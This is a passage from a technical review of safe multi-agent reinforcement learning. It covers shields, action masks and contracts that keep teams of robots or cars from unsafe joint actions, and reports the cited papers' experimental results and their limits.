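|S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, ρ is a lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities, and L is the longest delay before an unsafe action can be detected. With 28,224 pairs, ρ = 0.1 and L = 5, the limit is about 17 million tests. The learner can't tell from its data alone when it has finished, because an unmarked pair may be safe or may have escaped detection by chance.

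Castellano and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated robot in a square room with an obstacle in the middle. The robot moved at a constant speed and chose its direction. Their program divided positions, headings and actions into a grid of 28,224 state-action pairs. The robot first spent two million episodes learning which pairs were unsafe. Each episode began in a random state and ended when the robot hit something or after 100 steps.

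The robot then had to learn to drive to a target using only actions it presumed safe. It arrived safely in all 100 test runs. A robot trained with ordinary Q-learning succeeded in only 49 of 100, even after 50,000 episodes. But this comparison leaves out the two million earlier episodes in which the first robot had learned by crashing.

Heim and colleagues use a Gaussian process to reduce the number of crashes in this kind of learning. Their method estimates how many safe actions will remain after each move and avoids moves that probably leave too few. It can't guarantee safety until the estimates are accurate, so they recommend it for systems where failures are costly but not critical.

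### Crashing in simulation

Castellano and colleagues' formula assumes that the learner can test any pair at will, which is easy in a simulator but not with a real robot. A team could make all its unsafe visits in a simulator, then start work in the real world with a list of unsafe pairs.

The list is complete only if everything that can cause harm in the real world can also cause it in the simulator. For example, a team can't learn to avoid ice in a simulator that leaves it out. Extra dangers in the simulator only make the team more cautious. The same condition applies to a cautious model. Ray and colleagues add that building a simulator usually takes a lot of data from the real system, and collecting that data can be dangerous.

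Rare dangers also have to occur in the simulation. A fault with a one-in-a-million chance takes a million tries on average to appear. Since the ban depends only on what is possible, designers can make such faults happen much more often in the simulator without changing which pairs are unsafe. They would need realistic probabilities only to compare the returns of the remaining policies.

### What more agents add

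Ten agents with five actions each have 5^10 = 9,765,625 joint actions. If 1% of these are unsafe and the team rules out each one only after it causes an accident, the team will have almost 98,000 accidents in a single state.

There are far fewer cases to learn if harm arises only between two agents at a time. The table shows how the numbers grow if each agent has five actions. Ten agents, for example, form 45 pairs with 25 combinations of actions each, or 1,125 in total.

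| Agents | Joint actions | Combinations for all pairs | Combinations for all groups of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,125 | 250 | 1,250 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 1,125 | 15,000 |
| 20 | about 95 trillion | 4,750 | 142,500 |

Each step also tests one combination for every pair of agents. If the agents are interchangeable, all pairs can share one list of 25 combinations.

But the team has to know in advance that harm only ever depends on pairs of agents, since no safe test can rule out a danger that arises only when three act together. Even if every collision involves just two robots, avoiding collisions may involve more. Suppose two robots approach a third from opposite sides in a narrow corridor, and neither can stop in time. The third could avoid either one alone by moving away, but it can't avoid both. The team is therefore outside its safe region even though each pair, considered alone,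 is within its own.

Agents can also endanger one another by exploring at the same time, as the two cars would if both stopped waiting at once. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, Ramponi and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by letting one agent explore while the others keep their policies fixed. Its theory covers games in which any agent's gain from changing its own policy equals the change in a single function shared by the whole team. A team qualifies if every agent receives the team-average reward.

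Their result for safe exploration relies on several assumptions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and each run lasts H steps.
- The agents know the rewards and costs, but not the transition probabilities.
- There is one limit on expected cost, and the team starts with a joint policy that meets it.
- Whatever permitted policies the others follow, each agent can find a policy that keeps the expected cost at least c below the limit.

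With high probability, the agents then stay within the cost limit while they learn and end up within ε of a Nash policy, which needn't be the best policy for the team. Apart from logarithmic factors, the main term in the number of samples is

n · |S|² · H^10 · (|A_1| + … + |A_n|) / (ε^5 c²),

where n is the number of agents and |A_i| is the number of actions of agent i. For ten agents with five actions each, the sum in brackets is only 50. But |S| counts the joint states, which can still grow exponentially with the number of agents. Doubling the length of a run multiplies the number of samples by 1,024, and halving ε multiplies it by 32. With a simulator that can sample any state and joint action, halving ε multiplies the number by only 8.

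The result doesn't extend to a ban on unsafe states and actions, because a ban rules out the margin c. Alatur and colleagues' experiments also used known transition probabilities, so they didn't test safe exploration. In one, two agents crossed a grid with a limit of 0.1 on the expected number of collisions. In the other, eight agents could cause a cost of 1 by crowding into the same choice, with a limit of 0.5. Both teams started with policies that had no cost and learned to use almost the whole limit. By the end, the two agents on the grid collided in one run out of ten.

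## How does a shield that sees the whole team work?

A central shield is a single component that receives the full state and each agent's proposed action, and replaces unsafe joint actions before the agents carry them out. It works from the first step of training, so the agents can propose any action while they learn, including random ones, without breaking the ban on unsafe states and actions.

### From a rule to a shield

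*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) showed how a program can build a shield for a single learner from a written safety rule. Designers write the rule in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. Its operator X means "at the next step" and G means "always", so G ¬collision means that no collision ever happens.

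One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Between 0 and 1 litres flow out per second, and between 1 and 2 flow in while the inlet valve is open. To limit wear, the valve has to keep each new setting for at least three seconds. With steps of one second, the rule for closing it is

G( (open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close) ).

The program turns such rules into a shield in four steps:

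1. It translates them into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that follows a run step by step and enters a failure state as soon as the run breaks a rule. The tank's automaton has six ordinary states, which record the valve's setting and how recently it changed.
2. It reads in the designers' abstract model, which lists what can happen next. For the tank, the model divides the water level into 100 bands of one litre each.
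3. It combines the two into a game between the controller and an opponent that stands for the environment. The opponent can choose any observation that the model allows, and the controller loses if the automaton fails. The tank's game has 6 × 100 states, plus one for failure and one for events outside the model.
4. It solves the game by repeatedly deleting states from which the controller might lose, as in the earlier calculation of the safe region. The shield then allows exactly those actions that keep the game among the remaining states.

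The resulting shield never opens the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Once opened, the valve lets water in for at least three seconds, which can add 6 litres, and the automaton treats any level above 99 as unsafe. When the tank runs low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres. The same water level can be safe or unsafe depending on when the valve last moved, so the learner must also observe the automaton's state.

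The model contains no rewards, so in the tank example the learner still has to find out how energy use depends on the water level. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the model. In all four of their test settings, the program built the shield in less than seven seconds.

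### Which agent has to give way?

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues extended this method to joint actions. Their central shield replaces an unsafe joint action with a safe one that changes as few agents' actions as possible. If one agent tries to move into a cell where another is staying, the shield stops the moving agent and deducts a penalty from its reward.

Sometimes the shield can choose which agent to stop, as when both cars at the junction propose to go. Stopping car 1 earns the team 1 point and stopping car 2 earns it 2, but the shield has no information about rewards. The construction allows any safe replacement, as long as it is always the same one.

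This arbitrary choice can determine what the team learns. Suppose the team is in the trap described earlier, where only car 2 goes and the team earns 1 point per step. If car 1 tries going and the shield stops car 2, the team earns 2, so car 1 learns to go and the team reaches its best safe return. If the shield stops car 1 instead, the team still earns 1 and car 1 has no reason to change.

### What the learner records

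After a replacement, there are two actions to learn from, the one the learner proposed and the one the shield carried out. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish four ways to record this:

| Method | Recorded action | Recorded reward |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Proposed | As received |
| Adaption penalty | Proposed | As received, minus a penalty |
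| Safe action | Carried out | As received |
| Both | One record for each | Penalty for the proposed action only |

Recording the action that was carried out gives an accurate account, but some algorithms can only learn from actions their current policy chose, which excludes the shield's replacements.

With the naive method, the learner has no reason to avoid unsafe proposals, because the shield makes them harmless. If the shield always stops car 2, both cars can propose to go at every step and still earn the best safe return, but without the shield they would collide every time. A penalty discourages such proposals, but Alshiekh and colleagues point out that some may remain in the final policy, so the shield has to stay on after training, with or without the penalty.

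The size of the penalty matters too. Suppose the shield stops car 2 whenever both cars propose to go, and deducts c points from car 2's reward. The team average is then 2 − c/2, compared with 2 if car 2 proposes to wait, so any positive c teaches car 2 to wait. But if the team starts with only car 2 going, car 1 benefits from proposing to go only if 2 − c/2 is more than 1, so c must be below 2. With a larger penalty, car 1 keeps waiting and the team is stuck at 1 point per step.

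Experiments with single learners give conflicting results on penalties. Krasowski and colleagues trained five algorithms to stabilise a simulated quadrotor, with ten runs each. The adaption penalty led to the highest rewards and the fewest interventions, and beat the average of the unshielded algorithms. When unsafe actions were replaced with random safe ones, recording the action carried out made performance worse. Alshiekh and colleagues found that a penalty had the opposite effect on a 15-by-9 grid with a moving obstacle. The learner could submit a ranking of three actions, and the shield carried out the first safe one. Only the version with a ranking and no penalty found the best route. The two tests differ in task, algorithm and type of action, so it's unclear which difference matters.

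A ranking could also help a team. If the cars' first choice is for both to go and their second is for only car 1 to go, the shield will choose the better of the two possible replacements.

According to Alshiekh and colleagues, learning algorithms that converge without a shield also converge with one if the learner observes the shield's state and the rule for replacing unsafe actions never changes. The shield and the environment then form an ordinary Markov decision process. A central shield also resolves the conflict between the ban and the 2018 convergence proofs for networked agents, because agents can give every proposed action a positive probability while the shield stops the unsafe ones.

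### Dividing the map

A central shield's game grows exponentially with the number of agents. On a map with 100 free cells and five actions per agent, two agents have 250,000 combinations of positions and actions, three have 125 million, and four have 62.5 billion. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not build a central shield for more than two agents on their grid maps. They built each shield they used within two minutes, but don't list construction times by team size.

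Larger teams can use factored shields, each responsible for one part of the map, such as a block of three by three cells. Each agent a shield tracks is either in one of the nine cells or outside the block, and can choose one of five moves or ask to join or leave. That gives 4,900 combinations for two agents and about 24 million for four. A shield's size depends on how many agents its block can hold at once, not on the size of the whole team. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, object that the method therefore saves little unless very few agents interact.

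To cross a border, an agent requests permission from both the shield it is leaving and the shield it is joining. If either denies the request, the agent stays where it is. Since the second shield may deny it, the first has to keep the agent's cell free until the agent has left. This works on a grid because an agent there can always stop immediately, which a moving car cannot do.

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested both kinds of shield with two agents on four maps. The agents used CQ-learning, in which each agent learns independently and considers the other only where conflicts occur. Agents lost 1 point for each move, 10 for hitting a wall and 30 for hitting the other agent, and gained 100 for reaching the target. The table shows averages over ten training runs, measured after 1,000 episodes.

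| Map | Reward, no shield | Reward, central shield | Reward, factored shields | Collisions, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 89.53 | 93.85 | 93.74 | 0.40 |
| Pentagon | 88.96 | 88.44 | 84.88 | 0.20 |
| MIT | 30.38 | 73.94 | 37.96 | 0.90 |
| SUNY | 84.78 | 88.44 | 83.77 | 0.30 |

No collisions occurred with either kind of shield. On three maps, the central shield also led to higher rewards, perhaps because unsafe actions had destabilised learning. On the MIT map, agents with factored shields earned only about half as much as those with a central shield, although they took just 1.6 more steps on average. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues still describe the policies learned with the two kinds of shield as similar in quality.

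Four agents then trained to reach targets on an open plane without colliding. They used MADDPG, an algorithm that trains neural networks centrally and runs the agents separately. Over 20,000 training episodes, unshielded agents collided about 207 times in the first layout and 14,419 times in the second. Agents with factored shields never collided, but they earned less reward than the unshielded agents in the second layout. The program rounded positions to the nearest 0.1, so the guarantee applies to the rounded positions.

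### Shields that merge and split

Fixed borders can cause unnecessary waiting. Suppose one agent follows another across a border. The first shield has no information about whether the second will admit the agent in front, so it has to stop the one behind.

*Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) lets the borders move with the agents. Each agent starts with its own shield, which covers the states it can reach in the next k steps. At every step, the program groups agents that are close together and gives each group a merged shield. When the agents move apart, the shield splits again. If the whole team gathers in one place, a single central shield covers all the agents, but only for the next k steps, which keeps it small enough to compute during the run.

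On grid maps with four agents, fixed and dynamic shields both prevented all collisions, but agents with dynamic shields took fewer steps and earned more reward. Xiao and colleagues also tested larger teams whose agents had momentum and needed time to brake. The table shows the results for agents that had to spread out over several targets. "Penalty only" means collisions reduced the reward but nothing prevented them. Barrier functions prevent collisions by limiting how fast agents may approach danger.

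| Agents | Reward, penalty only | Collisions, penalty only | Reward, barrier functions | Reward, dynamic shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −84 | 1.3 | −75 | −77 |
| 8 | −119 | 10.0 | −118 | −112 |
| 12 | −141 | 38.2 | −138 | −129 |

Neither the barrier functions nor the dynamic shields allowed any collisions. The larger teams got higher returns with the shields than with the barrier functions, which suggests that the shields interfered less.

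These results assume a correct model. Even then, Brorholt and colleagues object, a shield that looks only k steps ahead doesn't guarantee safety forever. Suppose both robots in the corridor are moving at speed 3 with a gap of 17 cells, neither brakes unless the shield forces it to, and the shield covers only the next three moves. Each of the first two moves closes the gap by 6 cells, leaving 5. On the third, the shield makes one robot brake, so the gap closes by 5 cells, to 0. The robots haven't collided in those three moves, but they are still moving at speeds 3 and 2, and the next shield can't prevent a collision.

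The program can avoid this by checking where the last predicted step ends. Krasowski and colleagues describe methods that approve an action only if the predicted run ends in a set of states known to be safe for ever, or the episode is over by then.

### A backup plan at every step

A stationary robot with nothing moving near it is safe for as long as it stays there. Zhang, Bastani and Kumar (2019), in *MAMPS*, use this to avoid calculating the whole safe region. Each robot has a learned policy and a backup plan, which is to brake as hard as possible and then remain still. At every step, the program does the following:

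1. It simulates one step of the learned policies, then simulates the backup plan from the resulting state.
2. If all robots come to rest without a collision, the real robots take the learned actions.
3. Otherwise, the program switches the robots that would crash to the backup plan and simulates again, since a braking robot may now be in another's way.
4. If this doesn't help and there are no more such robots to switch, the whole team follows the backup plan.

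The last option always works if the model is correct, because the team took its previous step only after a simulation showed that the backup plan would be safe from the state the team is in now. If the team starts at rest, the same argument applies to every later step.

Switching robots to the backup plan gradually is much faster than testing every combination. With ten robots there are 1,024 ways to choose who follows the backup plan, and the program checks at most 11. However, it may make more robots brake than necessary. In the corridor, at speed 3 with a gap of 9, only one robot has to brake. But if neither does, the simulation shows both in a crash, so the program makes both brake. A backup plan that only brakes also limits the team, because the program treats a crash as unavoidable when a robot could avoid it only by swerving.

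The tests used three or four robots and three or four obstacles, with 500 episodes for each combination. With four of each, a robot using only its learned policy stayed safe in fewer than half of its episodes. MAMPS kept every robot safe in every episode, as did a simpler shield that makes the whole team brake whenever one robot is in danger. Robots reached their goals far more often with MAMPS than with the simpler shield, in many cases by a factor of ten. Teams of three using MAMPS did nearly as well as without a shield, but teams of four did much worse, probably because the robots got in each other's way and braked more often. All of these policies were trained in simulation without a shield, so the experiment tested safety only after training.

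### When the model is wrong

All these guarantees depend on the model. In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues use, the controller automatically wins if the environment does something outside the model, so the guarantees no longer hold after such an event. For example, if the corridor model leaves out brake failures, a single failure at the smallest gap the shield allows makes a collision unavoidable.

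Krasowski and colleagues note that designers can check that the model allows everything in recordings of the real system. But a model that omits a rare fault will still pass this check if the fault never occurred during recording. Fulton and Platzer, whose work Krasowski and colleagues review, start with several candidate models and use observations to detect wrong ones. Their guarantee holds if at least one candidate is correct throughout.

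Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compare four groups of methods in their survey *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems*. They credit only shielding with guarantees that hold in practice as well as in theory, and they list known dynamics among shielding's requirements.

Xiao and colleagues also tried learning the model, by training a neural network on 300,000 runs to predict each agent's next position. With shields based on this model, the safety rate stayed above 90% for teams of four and eight agents, a smaller drop than with penalties alone. This rate appears to be the share of steps without a collision, so 90% would mean collisions in a tenth of steps. The agents collected the training data by acting randomly without a shield, so the ban on unsafe states and actions didn't apply during that stage. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that prediction errors can build up over several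 steps and weaken the guarantee.

Probabilistic shields estimate the risk of each action and block those that are too risky. Krasowski and colleagues recommend such methods when designers can't put firm limits on errors and disturbances, but warn that some unsafe actions will get through. If a shield lets through one unsafe action in every 100,000 potentially unsafe decisions, and the team makes ten such decisions per second, an unsafe action will get through about every three hours.

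Much recent work focuses on shields that adapt or rely on probabilities, including *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) and *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines probabilistic shields with learned models.

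Some people and vehicles outside the team could cause a crash whatever the team does. Krasowski and colleagues note that designers therefore often weaken the rule to exclude unavoidable accidents caused by others. A team that satisfies the weakened rule can still be in a crash.

### Late or missing information

If sensors are inaccurate, the shield can allow only actions that are safe in every state that fits the readings. In the corridor, both robots would have to brake at a reading of 9 if that reading could be wrong by one cell. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) tested shields for a learner that sees only part of the state. In its experiments, shielded learners never broke the safety rule, while unshielded ones did.

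Delays require larger margins. Suppose the robots' commands take effect one move late and both are travelling at speed 3. If no braking command is on its way, together they cover 6 cells before they start to slow down and 6 more while they brake, so they need a gap of 12 instead of 6. With a delay of two moves they need 18. But if both have received a braking command that is about to take effect, a gap of 6 is enough. The shield therefore has to keep track of commands that haven't taken effect yet.

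*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) builds observation delays into the game by making the controller choose its actions several steps in advance. If several safe replacements are available, one version of the shield picks the action likely to need the fewest corrections later. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes tests of such shields in the driving simulator CARLA, where they had to prevent collisions with pedestrians and between cars at intersections. These shields guarantee safety only if the delay is no longer than their designers planned for.

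A central shield also has to receive every agent's proposed action and reply at each step. Garg and colleagues list communication delays and errors among the challenges for verifying multi-robot systems. If no reply arrives, the robot needs a default action that is safe without the shield's approval. In the corridor, it can brake, because braking never uses more space than the move the shield would have approved.

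## Can each agent keep the team safe by limiting only its own actions?

Suppose the two cars at the junction explore without a central shield, and each independently goes with probability 0.1 at each step. Both go in 1% of steps, so the chance of at least one collision within 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.99^1000, or about 99.996%. Exploring less only delays the collision, so at least one car must never go.

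In larger problems, designers can give each agent an action mask, the list of actions it may take at the current step. The agents can then explore within their masks without exchanging messages, provided that every combination of actions the masks allow is safe.

### Every combination has to be safe

Let M_i(s) be the set of actions that agent i takes with positive probability in state s. Because the agents choose independently, the probability of a joint action is the product of their separate probabilities, which is positive exactly when every factor is positive. The joint actions that can occur are therefore all the combinations of one action from each agent's set. This collection is called the Cartesian product, M_1(s) × … × M_N(s). As before, let A_safe(s) contain the joint actions that are allowed and certain to keep the team in its safe region. The hard constraint then requires, in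 every state the team can reach,

M_1(s) × … × M_N(s) ⊆ A_safe(s).

At the junction, A_safe contains three of the four joint actions, but any pair of masks that permits all three also permits the collision.

| Mask of car 1 | Mask of car 2 | What can happen | Best return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Wait | Neither goes | 0 |
| Go or wait | Wait | Car 1 goes alone, or neither goes | 20 |
| Wait | Go or wait | Car 2 goes alone, or neither goes | 10 |
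| Go or wait | Go or wait | Anything, including a collision | Unsafe |

If each car may take only actions that are safe whatever the other does, both must wait and the team earns nothing. If car 2 commits to waiting, car 1 can safely go, and the team recovers its 2 points per step. Adalat and colleagues use the same two-by-two problem to show why agents need such commitments.

Some safety rules leave the agents almost no freedom. In *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis give the example of a rule that an even number of agents must pick a certain action. If one agent changes its choice, the number becomes odd, so the masks can permit only one joint action at a time. With ten agents and two actions each, 512 joint actions are safe, but the masks have to exclude 511 of them.

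However, restricting each agent's actions separately doesn't shrink the safe region if every agent sees the full state. Wherever a central controller has a safe joint action, designers can allow each agent only its part of that action. This could even achieve the best safe return, because the best safe policy needs no randomness. But designers usually have to choose each agent's mask, the set of actions it may take, before they know the rewards. If every mask allows only one action, the team has nothing to learn, and larger masks may still exclude the joint action that would have earned the most.

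Masks can also depend on anything that all agents observe, such as a clock. In the earlier example where car 2 must earn a minimum return, the cars can earn as much as they would under a central controller by following a timetable that assigns some steps to car 2 and the rest to car 1.

### Adding actions one at a time

The 2022 method of Melcer and colleagues turns a central shield into one mask per agent. For each state, the method picks any safe joint action and puts each agent's part in that agent's mask. It then goes through the agents in turn and tries to add more actions to their masks. It adds an action only if every combination the action would form with the other agents' masks is safe.

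The program also rejects an action if it would leave the agents unable to work out the shield's next state. Suppose several agents each control a valve and observe only the flow of water. If no water flows through a teammate's valve, the valve may be closed, or it may be open and the supply may have stopped by chance. An agent that can't tell which happened may not know which mask applies next.

Suppose the program starts with both cars waiting at the junction and checks car 1 first. Adding "go" for car 1 creates only the safe case in which car 1 goes alone, so the program allows it. Adding "go" for car 2 would then create the collision, so the program blocks it. The team can now earn 20. If the program checks car 2 first, the team can never earn more than 10, because learning doesn't change the masks.

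The order of the agents therefore sets their priority. Melcer (2025), in *Safe Multi-Agent Learning via Shielding in Decentralized Environments*, compares this to a stop sign, where drivers know in advance who has priority. High-priority agents are allowed as many actions as possible, provided that the others always have at least one safe action left.

Melcer and colleagues prove that the resulting masks enforce the same safety rule as the central shield. They tested the masks on the four grid maps that ElSayed-Aly and colleagues had used, with two agents that had to swap places. The central shield allowed 23.30 of the 25 joint actions on average, and the masks allowed 22.07, or 5% fewer. But the number of allowed actions is a poor guide to the return. At the junction, the masks always exclude one of the three safe joint actions, and the team loses either nothing or half its return, depending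 on which action is excluded.

The table shows the average return over ten training runs with random starting positions, with standard errors.

| Map | Central shield | Separate masks | No shield | Collisions per 100 episodes, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 78.6 ± 2.2 | 76.1 ± 2.0 | 83.6 ± 1.4 | 2.0 |
| MIT | 82.6 ± 0.2 | 83.2 ± 0.2 | 81.4 ± 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Pentagon | 88.4 ± 0.5 | 80.3 ± 3.5 | 89.1 ± 0.3 | 0.9 |
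| SUNY | 78.1 ± 0.4 | 73.1 ± 1.7 | 77.3 ± 0.4 | 0.4 |

Neither kind of shield allowed any collisions. Melcer and colleagues conclude that neither consistently earns more and that the differences are generally within the margin of error. That is fair for ISR and MIT, but the masks lowered the return by 8 points on Pentagon and 5 on SUNY, both more than twice the standard error of the difference.

In a second test, two agents with momentum observed only their relative position. Agents using the masks earned about 10 points more than agents using the central shield. Unshielded agents broke the safety rule between 34 and 116 times per 100 episodes, depending on how they started.

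The method still needs a central shield to start from, so it doesn't avoid the exponential growth with the number of agents. For two agents on a grid, the central shield had 71,130 states before the program removed duplicates, although it tracked only their relative positions. With momentum, it had 170,348. Melcer and colleagues also report writing several versions of their environment models with "subtle but serious bugs" before getting them right, and any errors in a model carry over to the masks built from it.

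### When agents see different things

If agents observe different parts of the state, designers can't choose the masks for each state separately. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) gives an example with two agents and two states. In one state the agents must pick the same action, and in the other they must pick different ones. Only agent 1 can tell the states apart.

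If the designers make agent 1 always pick action 0, agent 2 needs to know the state to match or differ, so no mask works for agent 2. If they instead make agent 2 always pick action 0, agent 1 can adapt, and the team is safe.

Reasoning from one agent's point of view quickly becomes unmanageable. Melcer describes a case where agent 1 knows that certain states are impossible, but agent 2 doesn't. Agent 1 still has to consider what it would believe in those states, because agent 2 considers those beliefs when deciding what is safe.

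The 2024 method avoids this by treating the whole choice as one logical puzzle. For each state, the program lists the largest sets of masks whose combinations are all safe. It then looks for a selection that meets three conditions:

- Each state gets exactly one of its listed sets.
- An agent may take an action after an observation only if the selected masks permit it in every state that could produce that observation.
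- Every observation leaves the agent at least one action.

A SAT solver, a program that finds true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, then searches for a solution. If it finds one, the masks are safe without any communication. Whether safe masks exist is undecidable in general, which means no program can answer correctly in every case. Because this method always stops, it sometimes reports failure even though safe masks exist, such as masks that rely on a longer memory.

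Melcer and colleagues tested the method in a game where two agents have to move at every step but see only the adjacent cells. Each has a torch that reveals the other agent for one step if it is within five cells, and then has to recharge. Earlier methods for building masks failed in this game. The table shows average returns for some of the settings.

| Grid | Steps to recharge | Masks from current observation | Masks with one step of memory | Central shield | No shield |
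|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 3 | 65.4 | 74.9 | 84.7 | 83.4 |
| 6 × 6 | 6 | −23.8 | 30.0 | 76.9 | 83.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 2 | −52.4 | 57.2 | 16.9 | 43.2 |
| 10 × 10 | 3 | −109.6 | 38.1 | 14.5 | 18.3 |

Unshielded agents broke the safety rule five to nine times per 100 episodes in these settings. On the smaller grid, preventing these violations without communication substantially lowered the return. With a slow torch, agents using masks with memory earned 47 points less than agents under the central shield. Memory helps because an agent that has just seen its teammate knows which moves are safe for a short time afterwards. However, the time needed to build the masks can grow exponentially with the length of the memory.

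On the larger grid, the masks with memory earned more than the central shield, whose returns varied widely between runs. Discussing similar results in another test, Melcer and colleagues suggest that a central shield may block an action because of something the agent can't see, so the environment seems to change unpredictably while the agent learns. A mask is more consistent because it depends only on what the agent observes.

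*Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, April 2026) gave agents a longer memory. Designers describe safe behaviour for the whole team in a small formal language, and a program turns this description into a local shield for each agent. The shield tracks every situation consistent with the agent's observations so far. In one example, two agents can't see anything, but their starting positions are known. The designers specify a safe sequence of three moves that takes both to their targets, so the agents only have to count their steps.

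Yang and Yoshida then tested two general rules on small grids with agents that chose at random among their permitted actions. Agents following either rule never collided, whereas unshielded agents collided in 73% to 99% of runs. The cautious rule mostly kept the agents in place, so all of them reached their targets in at most 5.5% of runs. The more permissive rule raised this to 93% for two agents that could see two cells in each direction.

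With three agents that could see only one cell, the local shields built with the permissive rule reached a point where they could offer no action as safe in 41% of runs on the 4-by-4 grid. These runs don't count as collisions, but the safety guarantee ends there, and a real robot would still have to do something. The agents would be safe if they all stood still, so the failures probably arise because the program chooses the masks for different situations separately. Yang and Yoshida propose adding the SAT-based method in future work.

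### Promises in a fixed order

Brorholt and colleagues calculate a small shield for each agent from the variables that the agent observes, instead of building a central shield. This often fails if the agent has to allow for anything its teammates might do, so the method lets it rely on promises, which are safety rules that other agents' shields enforce.

The main example is a line of ten cars. A random process drives the front car, and learning agents drive the other nine. Each agent observes its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them, which must stay above 0 and below 200 metres. No agent in the middle can guarantee this alone, because the car behind might hit it and bring it to a standstill, and then it couldn't control the gap ahead.

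The solution is for each car to guarantee that it won't hit the car in front. The rear car can do this without relying on any other car. The next car relies on the rear car's guarantee, and so on up the line. In general, the designers number the agents, and each agent may rely only on guarantees from lower-numbered agents. Brorholt and colleagues prove that the whole team is safe if the local shields are compatible and each one enforces its own guarantee, assuming the guarantees it relies on hold.

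The order prevents circular arguments. Suppose car 1 may enter the junction because car 2 will avoid a collision, and car 2 may enter because car 1 will avoid one. Both cars then go, and they collide. With a fixed order, car 2 could first promise to wait, which it can do whatever car 1 does, and car 1 could then go. Brorholt and colleagues leave the choice of promises to the designers, who would have to know that this order is better than the reverse.

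This approach is much faster than building a central shield. With only three cars, the central shield calculation was less than 3% complete after 12 hours. When Brorholt and colleagues reduced the maximum gap to 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds. For the full range of gaps, they calculated one car's shield in 6.5 seconds and reused it for all nine agents.

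The agents can also learn in sequence if each depends only on agents that have already finished training. Brorholt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the result is Pareto-optimal, meaning no agent can do better without another doing worse. This is a weak guarantee for a team. At the junction, "only car 2 goes" is Pareto-optimal because any change that helps car 1 hurts car 2, but it yields half the best safe return.

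In the line of cars, a policy's score was the sum of all gaps over 100 seconds, so lower was better. Learning in sequence with shields gave a score of 26,435, an average gap of about 29 metres. The best unshielded policy, trained with MAPPO, scored 16,854, or about 19 metres, but its cars drove so close that they risked a crash. Part of the difference may come from the learning algorithms rather than the shields.

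In a second example, ten units of a chemical plant passed liquid to one another and to two consumers, with limits on how full or empty the tanks could get. One unit couldn't guarantee its supply alone, so the designers added a guarantee that the units would never run dry. Agents that learned in sequence with shields were both safe and better performing, reaching a cost of 172, compared with 291 for the best unshielded policy and 292 for a shielded policy that chose all actions centrally.

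### Promises that depend on each other

Sometimes no order works, because two agents each need something from the other. In June 2026, Adalat and colleagues removed the need for an order by checking all the promises at once. They call a list of promises, one for each agent, a contract. A program certifies it in four steps:

1. It checks that the promises together imply the team's safety rule.
2. It translates each promise into an automaton that enters a failure state once the agent has broken the promise beyond repair.
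3. It combines the automata with a model of the environment and repeatedly deletes states, as in the calculation of the safe region. A state remains only if some set of masks has no combination of actions that could lead to a deleted or failed state.
4. If every starting state remains, the program certifies the contract and chooses a set of masks for each remaining state.

This avoids the circular argument at the junction because the program tests the masks themselves. Masks that let both cars go allow the collision, so they fail in step 3 however the designers justify them.

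In one of the test games, two agents have to stand on pressure plates to hold doors open while a third, the runner, crosses to a goal. The safety rule requires that the runner always have a way back until it reaches the goal. If the runner has to allow for anything the others might do, it can never pass a door, because someone might step off a plate. It can go through if the other two promise to stay on their plates until it reaches the goal.

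Adalat and colleagues prove three theorems:

- If the agents start in a certified state and keep to their masks, the team's safety rule holds in every possible run.
- If the library of certified contracts includes one that permits a best safe policy, then the best policy available under the library earns the best safe return.
- If the team changes contracts only between episodes, and each episode starts in a state that its contract covers, every episode is safe.

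The team can therefore reach the optimal return only if the library contains a suitable contract. At the junction, a library that contains only "car 1 always waits" limits the team to a return of 10, however long it trains. Each agent must also be able to work out its own mask without messages, using only the current contract and its own observations.

To build the library, the program tries many combinations of short promises, such as "always keep a safe gap". The table shows how many it tried and certified in the six test environments.

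| Environment | Safety rule | Contracts considered | Contracts certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | Gaps between cars stay within limits | 12,001 | 22 |
| Connector | Agents keep reserved routes clear | 4,097 | 81 |
| Flatland | Trains never block one another permanently | 4,097 | 337 |
| Level-Based Foraging | No agent tries to load food without enough help | 4,097 | 390 |
| Pressure Plate | The runner always has a way back | 2 | 1 |
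| RWARE | Empty warehouse robots don't block loaded ones in a queue | 1,369 | 16 |

The largest search covered 12,001 candidate contracts but certified only 22. A search of 4,097 certified 390, the most of any search. Most of these contracts add little, since in each environment at most two of the contracts kept by the program required more than the safety rule itself.

All six environments had only two or three learning agents. The number of candidate contracts grows exponentially with team size. If each agent has 100 possible promises, two agents have 10,000 possible contracts and five have 10 billion. The certification also works with the team's joint state, so for now it doesn't scale as well as the fixed order of Brorholt and colleagues.

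### Choosing a contract by its return

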